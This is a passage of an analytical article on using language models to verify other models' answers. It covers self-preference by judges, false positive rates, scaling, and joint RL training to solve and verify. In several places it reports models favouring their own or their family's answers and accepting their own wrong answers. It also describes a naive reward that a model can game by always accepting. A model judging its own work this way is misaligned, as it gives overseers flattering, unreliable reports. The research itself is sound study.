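Comparing within rows, A seems to favor its own errors by 20 points and B seems not to favor its own at all. Comparing within columns, each model accepts 10 points more of its own errors than the other model does. The rows differ because A's errors are more convincing to both models. Averaging the two column differences gives an own-error effect of 10 points and cancels any difference in leniency between the verifiers.

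The hidden-author test by Jin and colleagues is a larger version of this design. Its odds ratios, all above 2, are the best evidence that a model has particular trouble with its own errors. The test treats all other models the same, even close relatives such as Gemma-4 and MedGemma, so it doesn't show whether a model also has trouble with a related model's errors. It also measures false acceptances rather than gain, and a different verifier with a lower FPR could still be a worse choice if it rejects many correct answers.

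Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) applied the same logic to model families in *Who Judges Matters*. Judges from Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 compared pairs of answers to 194 open-ended prompts, and no judge saw an answer it had written. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 16 points more support than it gave other families' answers, while the Yi judge showed no preference for Yi's. This measure, which compares a single judge's support for different families, correlated at 0.95 with the quality of the candidates.

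Comparing judges on the same candidates gave a different result. Each of the four judges supported its own family's answers more than the other three judges did, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others, a difference of 7.6 points. Yi's answers received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others, also a difference of 7.6 points. Controlling for human judgments of quality did not reduce the effect.

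Awuni and colleagues also tested possible explanations for the family effect. The likelihood a judge assigned to an answer predicted whether the judge supported it, but embedding similarity, measured with the same encoder that Lu and colleagues used, did not. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it per token, and accounting for this shrank the family effect by 61%, though familiar text may also be better in ways that affect the judge's choice. Answer order was a bigger problem than family, since swapping the two answers changed the winner in 55% of pairs.

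Other evidence on family preference is mixed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked medical answers from their own family an average of 1.27 places higher, out of eight, than judges from other families did. That average includes the judges' own answers, so it may reflect a preference for those alone. In *Re-Search* (2026), each of three judges rated its own family higher than the other two did, yet the Qwen judge still ranked its family last. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found no consistent family advantage with two newer judges. GPT-5.4 gave its own descriptions an average score of 0.48, while Gemini 3.1 gave them 0.58.

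All of these judges rated quality, and a preference of a few points between two acceptable essays may be weak evidence of whether a judge would accept a wrong number. A direct test would use problems with known answers and add a same-family term to Jin and colleagues' regression. It would need several models per family so that the estimated family effect doesn't depend on one unusual pair.

### Combining two reviewers

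A second model can also work alongside the first instead of replacing it. Song tested this on 30 Korean-language documents written by Claude Opus 4.6: ten code modules, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts. The same model planted five errors in each, 150 in total. Claude and three outside models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash) then reviewed the documents under ten conditions, three times each, for 900 sessions. A program matched their findings to the planted errors.

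No outside model was significantly better on its own than Claude in a fresh session. F1 score combines precision with the share of planted errors found. GPT-5.4 had the highest, at 32%, compared with 29% for Claude and 24% for the small Gemini 2.5 Flash. The ranking varied with the material, as Claude did best on code, with 41% against 37% for GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.4 led by 42% to 25% on tutorials.

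The main result concerns pairs of reviews in which the reviewer saw only the document:

| Reviews | Planted errors matched |
|---|---|
| One by Claude | 56 of 150 (37%) |
| One by GPT-5.4 | 64 of 150 (43%) |
| Two by Claude | 64 of 150 (43%) |
| One by each | 85 of 150 (57%) |

The mixed pair found 14 percentage points more of the errors than two reviews by Claude, a significant difference. But a single GPT-5.4 review found as many errors as two by Claude, so the mixed pair may have done better only because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 are the fairer comparison. On the 29 documents where both calls succeeded, they found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82. This 4-point difference could easily be due to chance (confidence interval −2 to 10).

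The two models did find partly different errors. Both reviewers caught only 35 of the 85 errors that the mixed pair found. Averaged over all runs, two reviews by Claude shared 52% of their matched errors, compared with 46% for one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised coverage by only about 1 point.

Several problems with the data limit what these figures can support:

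- The reviews by Claude have no raw output, only transcribed records. Song excluded one run of same-session self-review because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files. Fourteen failed calls to outside models are also missing from the analysis.
- Nobody checked the matching program by hand, and it can credit a finding for naming the right line without identifying the error.
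- The program compares findings with Korean keywords, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main run were in English, so it may have undercounted them.
- Claude's three runs matched 56, 37 and 29 errors. The headline comparison uses the best of them, and across the runs the mixed pairs ranged from 45% to 57% and the Claude pairs from 30% to 43%.
- GPT-5.4 ran inside a coding agent that could read files, and Song has no record of which directory it had access to.

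Song repeated the comparison on public data from an older benchmark, with Claude 3 Opus as the outside reviewer for answers by GPT-4 and Llama 2. The mixed pair of reviews gained 0.5 points over two same-model reviews, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

Combining findings also differs from accepting or rejecting an answer. In Song's experiment, roughly 70% of the findings by Claude and GPT-5.4 matched no planted error, although some may have been real defects already in the document. A person can sort through such a list, but a filter that rejected an answer whenever either reviewer objected would catch more wrong answers and also reject more correct ones.

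### Capability first or difference first

For most solvers, capability is the first thing to consider when choosing a verifier. A more capable verifier can solve more of the problems the solver missed, while an outside model that is too weak may do worse than the solver checking itself, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did in Song's experiment. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that even a panel from seven model families did not meaningfully beat its best single judge. Between verifiers of similar capability, one with a different developer and architecture from the solver's is probably the better choice.

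The choice is harder when the solver is the strongest model available. Suppose the solver is right 80% of the time and, when checking its own work, accepts 95% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Keeping only the accepted answers raises accuracy to 83%. A weaker outside model that accepts 70% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones raises it to 88%, but accepts only 64 answers out of 100 instead of 92. The weaker model is the better verifier here if accepting a wrong answer has serious consequences and a person can handle the rejected cases.

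Evaluators can first screen candidate verifiers with little compute by having each one solve a sample of questions with known answers. They then count how often the candidate repeats the solver's answer when the solver is wrong, and how often it is right when the solver is right. These are the false positive rate and true positive rate the candidate would have if it only solved the problem again and compared answers. The two rates are more informative than the candidate's model family or how similar its prose is to the solver's.

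The screen can't replace a test of actual verdicts, because models differ in how strictly they judge. In *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026), Mistral-7B accepted about 71% of wrong answers, while Llama-3-8B rejected more than half of the correct ones. The test should include the solver itself in a fresh session, the strongest affordable model from the same family, and at least one capable model from outside that family. All should judge the same saved answers.

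Testing both verifiers on the same answers also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose one verifier accepts 50 of 100 wrong answers and another accepts 40, and they disagree on 30 of them. The margin of error on the 10-point difference is about 11 points. It would be about 14 if each verifier had judged a separate set of 100. Even the smaller margin is larger than the difference itself, so a difference of this size should be tested on more wrong answers before anyone pays extra for the second verifier.

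## How size and capability change the error rates

Lu and colleagues examined how error rates varied with size across their 21 post-trained models. Within each family, larger verifiers gave the right verdict more often and rejected fewer correct answers. But the share of wrong answers they accepted followed no consistent pattern and often rose with size, for example when DeepSeek models checked answers from other models in their family.

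Accuracy can improve while the FPR gets worse if a verifier simply becomes more willing to accept answers of every kind. Suppose the solver is right 60% of the time:

| Verifier | TPR | FPR | Verifier accuracy | Accepted, out of 100 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 70% | 35% | 68% | 56 | 15 points |
| Larger | 90% | 45% | 76% | 72 | 15 points |

The larger verifier is 8 points more accurate, but the answers it accepts are no more likely to be correct. It does discard fewer correct answers, so a filter leaves fewer questions unanswered and a system that resamples needs fewer attempts.

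A larger model's FPR could rise when it checks its own answers because its errors are subtler. That wouldn't explain the DeepSeek trend, because the intra-family average excludes a model's own answers. The largest model therefore checks only smaller models' answers, whose errors should be easier to catch. The cross-family comparison is fairer because all verifiers in a family judge the same solvers. In that comparison, better problem solvers had a slightly lower FPR.

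### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, found a clearer benefit from scale. They drew 128 solutions per problem, had a model score each one, and dropped those with low scores. Their "generation-verification gap" is verifier gain, computed for each problem and then averaged. They also report a relative gap, which divides each problem's gap by the room for improvement:

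relative gap = gap / (100% − accuracy of all solutions)

If a solver is right 60% of the time on a problem and 70% of the kept solutions are correct, the gap is 10 points and the relative gap is 25%.

Song and colleagues tested base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families on GSM8K and MATH, with each model checking its own solutions. When the model reasoned before giving a score from 1 to 10, the relative gap rose steadily with the computation used for pretraining. They conjecture that each doubling of that computation adds about the same amount to the relative gap, though the amount differs between families. For the smallest models, such as Qwen1.5-0.5B, the gap was zero or negative with nearly every scoring method.

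On some tasks, only a much larger model benefited from checking its own solutions. On 4×4 Sudoku puzzles, Qwen2 models of up to 7 billion parameters gained nothing, while the 72-billion-parameter model went from 9% to 26%.

The gap in percentage points showed no such trend with pretraining compute. In one comparison of Qwen2 models, it was 0.6 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 2.8 at 1.5 billion, 2.0 at 7 billion and 2.1 at 72 billion.

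The two measures can diverge like this even if larger models are no better at judging. Suppose three models of increasing size all have a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 45% on their own solutions, whatever the problem:

| Accuracy of all solutions | Accuracy of kept solutions | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 13 points | 17% |
| 50% | 67% | 17 points | 33% |
| 80% | 89% | 9 points | 44% |

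The relative gap more than doubles, but only because the larger models solve more problems. A rising relative gap is therefore weak evidence that verification itself improves with scale.

Another experiment by Song and colleagues provides better evidence because it varied the solver and the verifier separately. Larger Llama 2 and Qwen2 verifiers produced larger gaps when the solver was fixed, so they must have been better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. With the verifier fixed, larger solvers produced smaller gaps. Song and colleagues attribute this to errors that are harder to detect, but a better solver also leaves fewer errors to remove, which would shrink the gap by itself.

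Lu and colleagues found that Qwen3 and DeepSeek gain almost nothing from checking their own answers, which seems to contradict the scaling result. Verifier gain is measured in percentage points, and Song and colleagues found no trend in percentage points either, so part of the conflict comes from comparing different measures. The models also differ, since Song and colleagues used older base models, while Qwen3 and DeepSeek have been through reasoning post-training.

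Some evidence supports Lu and colleagues' explanation that these newer models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. These counts don't show whether the checks found any errors, but the explanation is plausible. If it is right, the low gains come from how these models solve problems, not from their size.

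### Where a stronger verifier helps

The number of parameters is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Zhou and colleagues instead measured a verifier's capability by how often it solved the problems itself. Over all problems, better solvers were also better verifiers, and the relationship was close to linear. It depended on difficulty, again measured by the 15 models' average success rate:

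| Problems | Average success rate | How balanced accuracy changes with the verifier's own success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10–30% | In mathematics, rises until the verifier solves 10–20%, then stays near 65%; flat in the other two domains |
| Medium | 40–50% | Rises steadily, with a correlation above 0.9 |
| Easy | 80–90% | Rises steadily until the verifier solves about 90%, then varies widely between models of similar capability |

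On hard problems, a verifier that solves the problem and compares answers can do worse than a coin toss. Suppose it always gets a three-option question wrong. It then rejects every correct answer, so its TPR is zero. If it and the solver pick at random between the two wrong options, it accepts half of the wrong answers, and its balanced accuracy is 25%. With more options, its balanced accuracy would be closer to 50%.

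Zhou and colleagues offer this kind of explanation for the scores below 50% on hard natural-language problems, some of which have three options. It also suggests why a somewhat stronger verifier helps little on these problems, since it still can't solve most of them. But "hard" here means hard for models of 2 to 72 billion parameters and GPT-4o. A current frontier model that solves nearly all of these problems may well verify them much better.

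Once candidate verifiers all solve about 90% of a set of easy problems, their solve rates no longer show which one verifies best, so choosing between them requires testing their verdicts.

Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as verifiers. GPT-4o's advantage was largest on problems of medium difficulty with weak or medium solvers, and it shrank when the solver was Qwen2.5-72B. On natural-language reasoning, both verifiers rejected fewer than half of that solver's wrong answers, and GPT-4o rejected fewer than Qwen2.5-7B did. A smaller verifier can therefore replace a larger one when the solver is strong, but mostly because neither helps much.

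### Strong solvers make errors that are harder to catch

Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong mathematics answers but 83% of Qwen3-32B's. Different problems can't explain the gap, because Zhou and colleagues used the same problems for every solver. They kept only problems that every solver had answered wrongly at least once, then drew one wrong answer per problem from each solver. They repeated the draw eight times and averaged the results.

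Grading errors matter more with strong solvers, but they are unlikely to explain most of the difference. If the verifier accepted 95% of the correct answers that had been marked wrong and 32% of the real mistakes, about 80% of Qwen3-32B's recorded mistakes would have to be grading errors to produce the observed result.

The same pattern appeared in all three domains and for nearly all verifiers. It also appeared when Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B verified in thinking mode, so longer reasoning did not remove it. The TPR changed much less, staying above 70% for most pairs and approaching 100% for the strongest solvers.

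One of their case studies shows how a strong solver's error can get past a verifier. Two people each pick a number at random from the first six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), and the solver must find the probability that the sum is even. The sum is even for 26 of the 36 possible pairs (25 with two odd primes and one with two 2s), so the answer is 13/18.

Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, including the one where a 2 and an odd prime give an odd sum. It then added the probabilities of all the cases and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction, calculated 13/18 and rejected the answer.

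GPT-4o made a different mistake on the same problem. It wrote early on that both numbers must be odd, but two 2s also give an even sum. The rest of the solution followed correctly from this false statement. Qwen2.5-72B accepted the solution and repeated the false statement in its own analysis, although it had solved the problem correctly when checking Llama's answer.

Qwen2.5-72B was evidently able to reject both solutions. Llama's solution contained a contradiction, and finding it gave the verifier a reason to redo the calculation. GPT-4o's solution contained no contradiction, so the verifier had to find the missing case. Case studies can't show how often this happens, but they suggest that a verifier should solve the problem before it reads the proposed solution. It would then have had 13/18 to compare with GPT-4o's answer.

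### Why weaker solvers gain more

A stronger solver leaves a verifier with fewer errors to remove, and more of those errors pass. A very weak solver has the opposite problem, because there are few correct answers to find. The gain therefore tends to peak in between, as in this invented example:

| Solver accuracy | TPR | FPR | Accuracy of accepted answers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 20% | 27% | 17 points |
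| 30% | 75% | 25% | 56% | 26 points |
| 60% | 88% | 35% | 79% | 19 points |
| 90% | 97% | 75% | 92% | 2 points |

Verification also brings the solvers closer together. The last two are 30 points apart without it and 13 points apart with it.

Zhou and colleagues found that verification by GPT-4o narrowed the accuracy gap between weaker and stronger solvers. On 181 mathematics problems with an average success rate of 70% to 80%, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 points less accurate than Gemma2-27B. Among the answers GPT-4o accepted, the difference was 2.5 points, so verification closed 75.5% of the gap. Over whole domains, rather than this one band of difficulty, verification closed more than 30% of the gap for most pairs of solvers.

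The larger solver may still be the better purchase. It remains 2.5 points ahead when both solvers have the verifier, and the measurement used 64 answers and 64 GPT-4o verdicts per problem. Those verdicts could easily cost more than switching to the larger Gemma model. The result is most useful to someone who has to use a small solver, for instance because it runs on their own hardware.

### The same trend with unit tests

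A polished explanation can mislead an LLM verifier, but it doesn't affect the result of a unit test. If strong solvers' errors passed only because they were well written, the trend should disappear when unit tests replace the LLM verifier.

In 2024, Stroebl and colleagues compared weaker and stronger models on two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to decide which programs were actually correct. Among programs that passed the original tests, a larger share of those written by weaker models were wrong. This relationship was stronger on tasks with poor tests.

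Iyengar reanalyzed their HumanEval data in October 2026 and found that the original tests accepted a larger share of wrong programs from stronger models. The share was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B and 31% for GPT-4o. The rank correlation between this share and model accuracy was 0.97 across 17 models on HumanEval and 0.95 across ten models on MBPP.

Iyengar calls this a replication, but the two papers use "false positive rate" for different quantities. For Stroebl and colleagues, it is the share of accepted programs that are wrong, or one minus precision. For Iyengar, it is the share of wrong programs that are accepted, as it is here. Both can be true at once. Suppose Vicuna-7B is right 10% of the time and GPT-4o 90% of the time, and the tests accept every correct program:

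| Solver | Correct, out of 1,000 | Wrong but accepted | FPR | Share of accepted programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 100 | 14 of 900 | 1.5% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 900 | 31 of 100 | 31% | 3% |

The tests catch nearly all of Vicuna's mistakes, but it makes so many that wrong programs still make up a larger share of its accepted programs than of GPT-4o's. In this example, Vicuna's accepted programs are correct 88% of the time, so even with unlimited attempts it would stay below the 90% that GPT-4o reaches in one. Stroebl and colleagues found real cases in which no number of attempts would let a weaker model match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

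The FPR probably rises because a strong model's wrong programs are nearly right. Stroebl and colleagues describe a program that was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so it passed. A weak model's program is more likely to fail on ordinary inputs, which almost any test will reveal.

### When a new threshold is enough

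Reward models score answers, and the user chooses the passing score. With the same passing score for both solvers, 16 of Iyengar's 19 reward models accepted the larger Llama solver's wrong answers more often than the smaller one's. Iyengar then set a separate passing score for each solver so that 90% of its correct answers passed. With these separate scores, only 9 of the 19 accepted the larger solver's wrong answers more often, about as many as expected by chance.

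This happens if the stronger solver's answers all score higher, whether they are right or wrong. Suppose the weaker solver's correct answers average 70 points out of 100 and its wrong ones 50. The stronger solver's average 80 and 60. In each group the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10:

| Solver | Passing score | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
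| Weaker | 57 | 90% | 24% |
| Stronger | 57 | 99% | 62% |
| Stronger | 67 | 90% | 24% |

The reward model separates right from wrong solutions equally well for both solvers, but the old threshold is too low for the new solver. Iyengar's test shows that a verifier's FPR can rise without the verifier losing its ability to recognize errors. The test covered only two solvers from one family on one benchmark, so it doesn't show that a new threshold will always be enough.

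Some of the rise in FPR that Zhou and colleagues measured could have the same cause. If an LLM verifier starts with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 32%, a uniform shift that raised the FPR to 83% would also raise the TPR to over 99%. The TPRs they measured did approach 100% for the strongest solvers. But a verifier that answers only "correct" or "incorrect" has no threshold to move, and neither does a fixed set of unit tests.

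### Measurements on newer models

Capability still affects how accurately 2026 models verify proofs. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports balanced accuracies from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro with low reasoning effort. The smaller open models accepted more flawed proofs than the frontier models did with each of three prompts. They were also less likely to give the same verdict when asked again.

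The paper calls the difference in balanced accuracy relatively small, but it could matter a lot in practice. If both models accepted 90% of correct proofs, the weaker verifier's false positive rate would be 37% and the stronger one's would be 15%. With a solver that is right 60% of the time, 21% of the proofs accepted by the weaker verifier would be wrong, compared with 10% for the stronger one.

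*Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) gave models 103 correct and 103 buggy programs and had them try to prove each program correct. The results give a TPR and an FPR for each model:

| Model | Correct programs "proved" | Buggy programs "proved" | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72 (70%) | 5 (5%) | 94% |
| GPT-5 mini | 56 (54%) | 38 (37%) | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 (40%) | 12 (12%) | 77% |
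| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11 (11%) | 2 (2%) | 85% |

GPT-5 mini accepted the second-largest share of correct programs but was the worst filter, because it also accepted more than a third of the buggy ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 made few false claims but rarely proved anything. Replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with a cheaper model could therefore produce many more errors or leave many more cases unproven, and a single accuracy figure would not show which.

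The strongest models can also be too strict. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models wrote programs to check whether an AI agent had completed its task. GPT-6 Astra ranked first, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3. Yet every model was better at rejecting invalid work than at accepting valid work. The true negative rate ranged from 79% to 96%, while the true positive rate varied more, from 21% to 70%.

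For every model, most of the valid solutions it failed to accept received an explicit "fail" rather than no verdict. The average TPR was 79% on tasks that required tool calls but 40% on programming tasks. A checking program has to allow for every acceptable way of doing the task, which may be why it rejects so much valid work. How well a model judges solutions by reading them is therefore a poor guide to how well it will write checks.

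None of these three papers varies solver strength as Zhou and colleagues did, so they don't show how quickly a 2026 verifier's FPR rises as the solver improves.

### When to measure again

A better solver usually improves the final answers, but old error rates can make the improvement look larger than it is. Suppose a team measured its verifier on a solver that was right 60% of the time, then switched to one that is right 85% of the time:

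| | TPR | FPR | Accepted, out of 100 | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old solver | 90% | 30% | 66 | 18% |
| New solver, forecast from the old rates | 90% | 30% | 81 | 6% |
| New solver, actual rates | 97% | 70% | 93 | 11% |

The new system is better than the old one but has twice the error rate that the team expects. Even without labels, the team can use the acceptance rate to detect that something has changed. With the old rates, the verifier could accept at most 90% of answers, however good the solver was, so an acceptance rate of 93% means that at least one of the rates has changed. An acceptance rate close to the forecast would not prove that the rates are unchanged, because changes in the TPR, the FPR and solver accuracy can cancel out.

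A better solver makes fewer errors, so it takes more questions to collect enough wrong answers to measure the new FPR. Correct answers are easy to collect, so a team that uses a scoring model can start by resetting the threshold to pass a chosen share of them, but it still needs wrong answers to measure the FPR at that threshold.

A new verifier's error rates also need to be measured, whether it is a cheaper model, a new version of the current one, or a larger model from the same family. Even the larger model may have a higher FPR.

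Error rates can change even if both models stay the same, because the questions change. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested whether models could spot made-up references in academic papers. On unfamiliar references, models with earlier training cutoffs tended to flag anything they didn't recognize. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41.1% of the genuine references in the original test and 75.9% of those in the unfamiliar set. If an unflagged reference counts as accepted, its TPR fell from 59% to 24%. Claude Opus 4.7, which has a later cutoff, wrongly flagged only 7.3% of the genuine references in the unfamiliar set. A verifier that relies on remembered facts therefore needs periodic testing on recent questions, even if the system hasn't changed.

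## What post-training changes

Post-training can make two models of the same size verify very differently. Lu and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, each in several sizes, and found that post-training raised average solver accuracy by 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. They don't say whether these are percentage points or relative increases. With the Qwen3 gain, a solver that started at 40% would reach 75% if the figure is in percentage points, but 54% if it is relative.

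The post-trained models rejected fewer correct answers, but when they checked their own work, they accepted more wrong answers and the gain from verification fell. For Qwen3, the gain also fell when models checked others in the same family. When models checked answers from a different family, the gain rose for both families, and it rose more for Qwen3.

Lu and colleagues conclude that reasoning post-training weakens self-verification and strengthens verification of other families. The results don't quite establish either half of that.

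### When the solver and the verifier change together

In self-verification, post-training changes the answers as well as the judge. A better solver leaves fewer errors to remove, so the gain can fall even if the model judges exactly as well as before. If the remaining errors are also harder to catch, the FPR rises too, as in this invented example:

| | Base model's wrong answers | Post-trained model's wrong answers |
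|---|---|---|
| Base model accepts | 50% | 80% |
| Post-trained model accepts | 30% | 65% |

The post-trained model is the better verifier in both columns, yet the false positive rate in self-verification rises from 50% to 65% because each model judges its own answers. Lu and colleagues had every verifier judge every solver, so they collected verdicts for all four cells, but they reported averages for each verification setting. Comparing the columns would show whether post-training made the models worse judges or only gave them harder errors to judge.

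The cross-family comparison is better because most of the solvers stay the same. But base and post-trained versions count as separate families, so a base Qwen3 verifier's average includes six strong post-trained Qwen3 solvers, while a post-trained Qwen3 verifier's includes five weaker base models instead. The other 26 solvers are identical. If every verifier gained 15 points on those 26, 5 on the strong solvers and 30 on the weak ones, the average gain would be 13 points for the base verifier and 17 for the post-trained one, even though they verify equally well.

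Qwen3-32B also has no base counterpart in the comparison, so including it in the post-trained average would mix the effect of model size with the effect of post-training. Some of the cross-family improvement is probably still real, because models that solve problems better are generally better at judging other models' answers.

### Checking while solving

Lu and colleagues attribute the small gains from self-verification to reasoning models already checking their work while solving. They base this on a search for phrases such as "wait". Most solutions by Qwen3 and DeepSeek contained at least one of these phrases, but hardly any by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 did.

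A difference that large shows that the models write differently, but the phrase search is a crude measure of checking. The list includes "mistake" and "that's not", which also occur where nothing is being checked, and longer solutions are more likely to contain a listed phrase by chance. If 2% of 100-word passages contained one by chance, so would 4% of 200-word solutions and 64% of 5,000-word ones. The search also misses checks that use none of the listed phrases, such as "substituting x = 4 back into the equation gives 12, as required".

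A phrase that signals a check also doesn't show that the check changed anything. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier analyses that found most of these checks to be "fake", meaning they have little effect on the final answer. *S²R* (2025) also reports that models tend to verify by solving the problem again, which misses any mistake they repeat. If the checks inside a solution rarely remove errors, they can't explain why a later check finds so few errors.

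Even if a model checks its work effectively while solving, the results would be hard to distinguish from those of a stronger solver that makes fewer and harder errors, which is the simpler explanation. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 answers wrong and can recognize 20 of those errors. If it checks only after solving, rejects those 20 answers and accepts the rest, accuracy among accepted answers rises from 60% to 75%. If it instead finds and fixes the 20 errors while solving, accuracy starts at 80%, and checking afterwards adds nothing because the model accepts all the remaining errors. A model that never made those 20 errors would produce the same figures without checking anything.

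An experiment has to interfere with the solution to separate these cases. Chen and colleagues took solutions by Qwen2.5-7B to 1,545 problems, had GPT-4.1 rewrite the opening steps to contain mistakes, and asked models to continue from there. A model that checks its work effectively should notice the mistakes and still reach the right answer. Training on problem solving barely improved this ability, while training on verification improved it considerably, even though the resulting model wrote much shorter solutions. Long solutions full of the word "wait" are therefore not a reliable sign of effective checking.

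The test used small Qwen2.5 models, not Qwen3 or DeepSeek, and mistakes that another model had inserted, which are often easier to recognize than a model's own. It doesn't rule out Lu and colleagues' explanation, but the safer explanation is that strong solvers make fewer errors and the remaining ones are harder to catch. Zhou and colleagues found that strong solvers' errors also get past other verifiers. The solver's own checking can't fully explain this unless it has already removed the errors that other verifiers would have caught. Both explanations predict a small gain from adding a second pass by the same reasoning model.

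### Training to solve and training to verify

Chen and colleagues tested more directly whether learning to solve problems also teaches a model to verify. They made two copies of each of three instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models. They rewarded one copy only for correct answers to mathematics problems and the other only for correct verdicts on its own solutions. The second copy's training data contained equal numbers of right and wrong solutions and excluded problems that the model never solved.

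Both copies trained for 1,000 steps with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They then judged solutions by a DeepSeek model:

| Model | Verifier accuracy before | After training to solve | After training to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
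| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

For the two smaller models, learning to solve problems either left verification unchanged or made it worse. For the largest model, most of the improvement in verification came from learning to solve, which weakens Chen and colleagues' general claim that better solving doesn't bring better verification. These results are accuracies, so a change in how readily a model accepts answers could explain part of any difference.

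A shift of that kind does occur in much smaller models. In *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025), GRPO often reduced one type of verification error but increased the other in models with 1 to 16 million parameters. The paper calls this a superficial improvement, because a model that had become better at verifying would make fewer errors of both types. Lu and colleagues' self-verification results look similar, since their models rejected fewer correct answers but accepted more wrong ones.

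The copies trained only to verify also became good solvers. Their average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was within 1.5 points of that of the copies trained to solve, and the 7-billion-parameter copy trained to verify used about a quarter as many tokens as the one trained to solve. The small difference in accuracy is less remarkable if training to solve achieved little. On MATH-500, majority voting by the smallest model scored 52.2% before training, 54.2% after training to solve and 55.2% after training to verify.

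Adding the smallest model's own verdicts to that vote raised the MATH-500 score by another 1.2 points for the copy trained to verify, but lowered it by 1.2 points for the copy trained to solve.

### Rewarding answers and verdicts together

A developer usually wants one model that does both jobs. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers*, trained solving and verifying in a single reinforcement-learning process. Each training step works like this:

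1. The system draws a batch that mixes mathematics problems with solutions the model wrote in recent steps.
2. For each problem, the model writes a group of solutions. A program compares the answers with the key, gives a reward of 1 for each correct one, and stores all the solutions for later verification.
3. For each stored solution, the model writes a group of verdicts, each ending in "Yes" or "No". The program already knows whether the solution is correct, so it can reward the right verdicts.
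4. GRPO updates the model on both kinds of response.
5. The system deletes solutions older than a set number of steps, so that the model practices on the mistakes it makes now.

Zhang and colleagues found that a plain reward of 1 for every right verdict worked poorly. As the model improves, most of its stored solutions are correct, and it can earn nearly the full reward by always accepting. They therefore made the reward depend on how many of the G solutions to the same problem were right:

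reward for accepting a correct solution = 2 × (number of wrong solutions) / G

reward for rejecting a wrong solution = 2 × (number of correct solutions) / G

If six of eight solutions are correct, the verifier earns 0.5 for accepting a correct one and 1.5 for rejecting a wrong one. Always accepting and always rejecting both earn 0.375 on average, half of what a perfect verifier earns. In general, the average reward on a problem is proportional to 1 + TPR − FPR, so it rises only when the verifier gets better at separating correct from wrong answers.

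That is the intention, but the published equations only partly achieve it. GRPO divides each reward by the spread of rewards in its group. All the verdicts in a group concern the same solution, so every right verdict earns the same amount, and the division cancels out that amount. The weights therefore matter only when they are zero, which happens when the solutions to a problem were all correct or all wrong. Dropping those cases may still help a good deal, since many of a strong model's correct solutions come from problems it always gets right.

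Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to both solve problems and verify solutions. Averaged over five benchmarks, this joint training beat training on solving alone by 0.7 points for the larger model and 3.7 for the smaller. The larger model then judged its own solutions to MATH-500 with 87.2% accuracy, up from 73.2% before training.

Accuracy again hides most of what matters. The model had solved 83.6% of the problems, so accepting everything would have scored 83.6%. Zhang and colleagues also report F1, which combines precision and TPR, and the two scores together imply how many answers each verifier accepted:

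| Verifier | Accuracy | Correct answers accepted, of 418 | Wrong answers accepted, of 82 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trained model itself | 87.2% | 414 | 60 | 3.7 points |
| GPT-4o | 85.2% | 402 | 58 | 3.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89.0% | 411 | 48 | 5.9 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.2% | 418 | 49 | 5.9 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.0% | 296 | 43 | 3.7 points |

After training, the model still accepted 73% of its own wrong answers. It matched GPT-4o despite having only 7 billion parameters, but the untrained Llama model gave the same gain. The trained model did reject far fewer correct answers than Llama.

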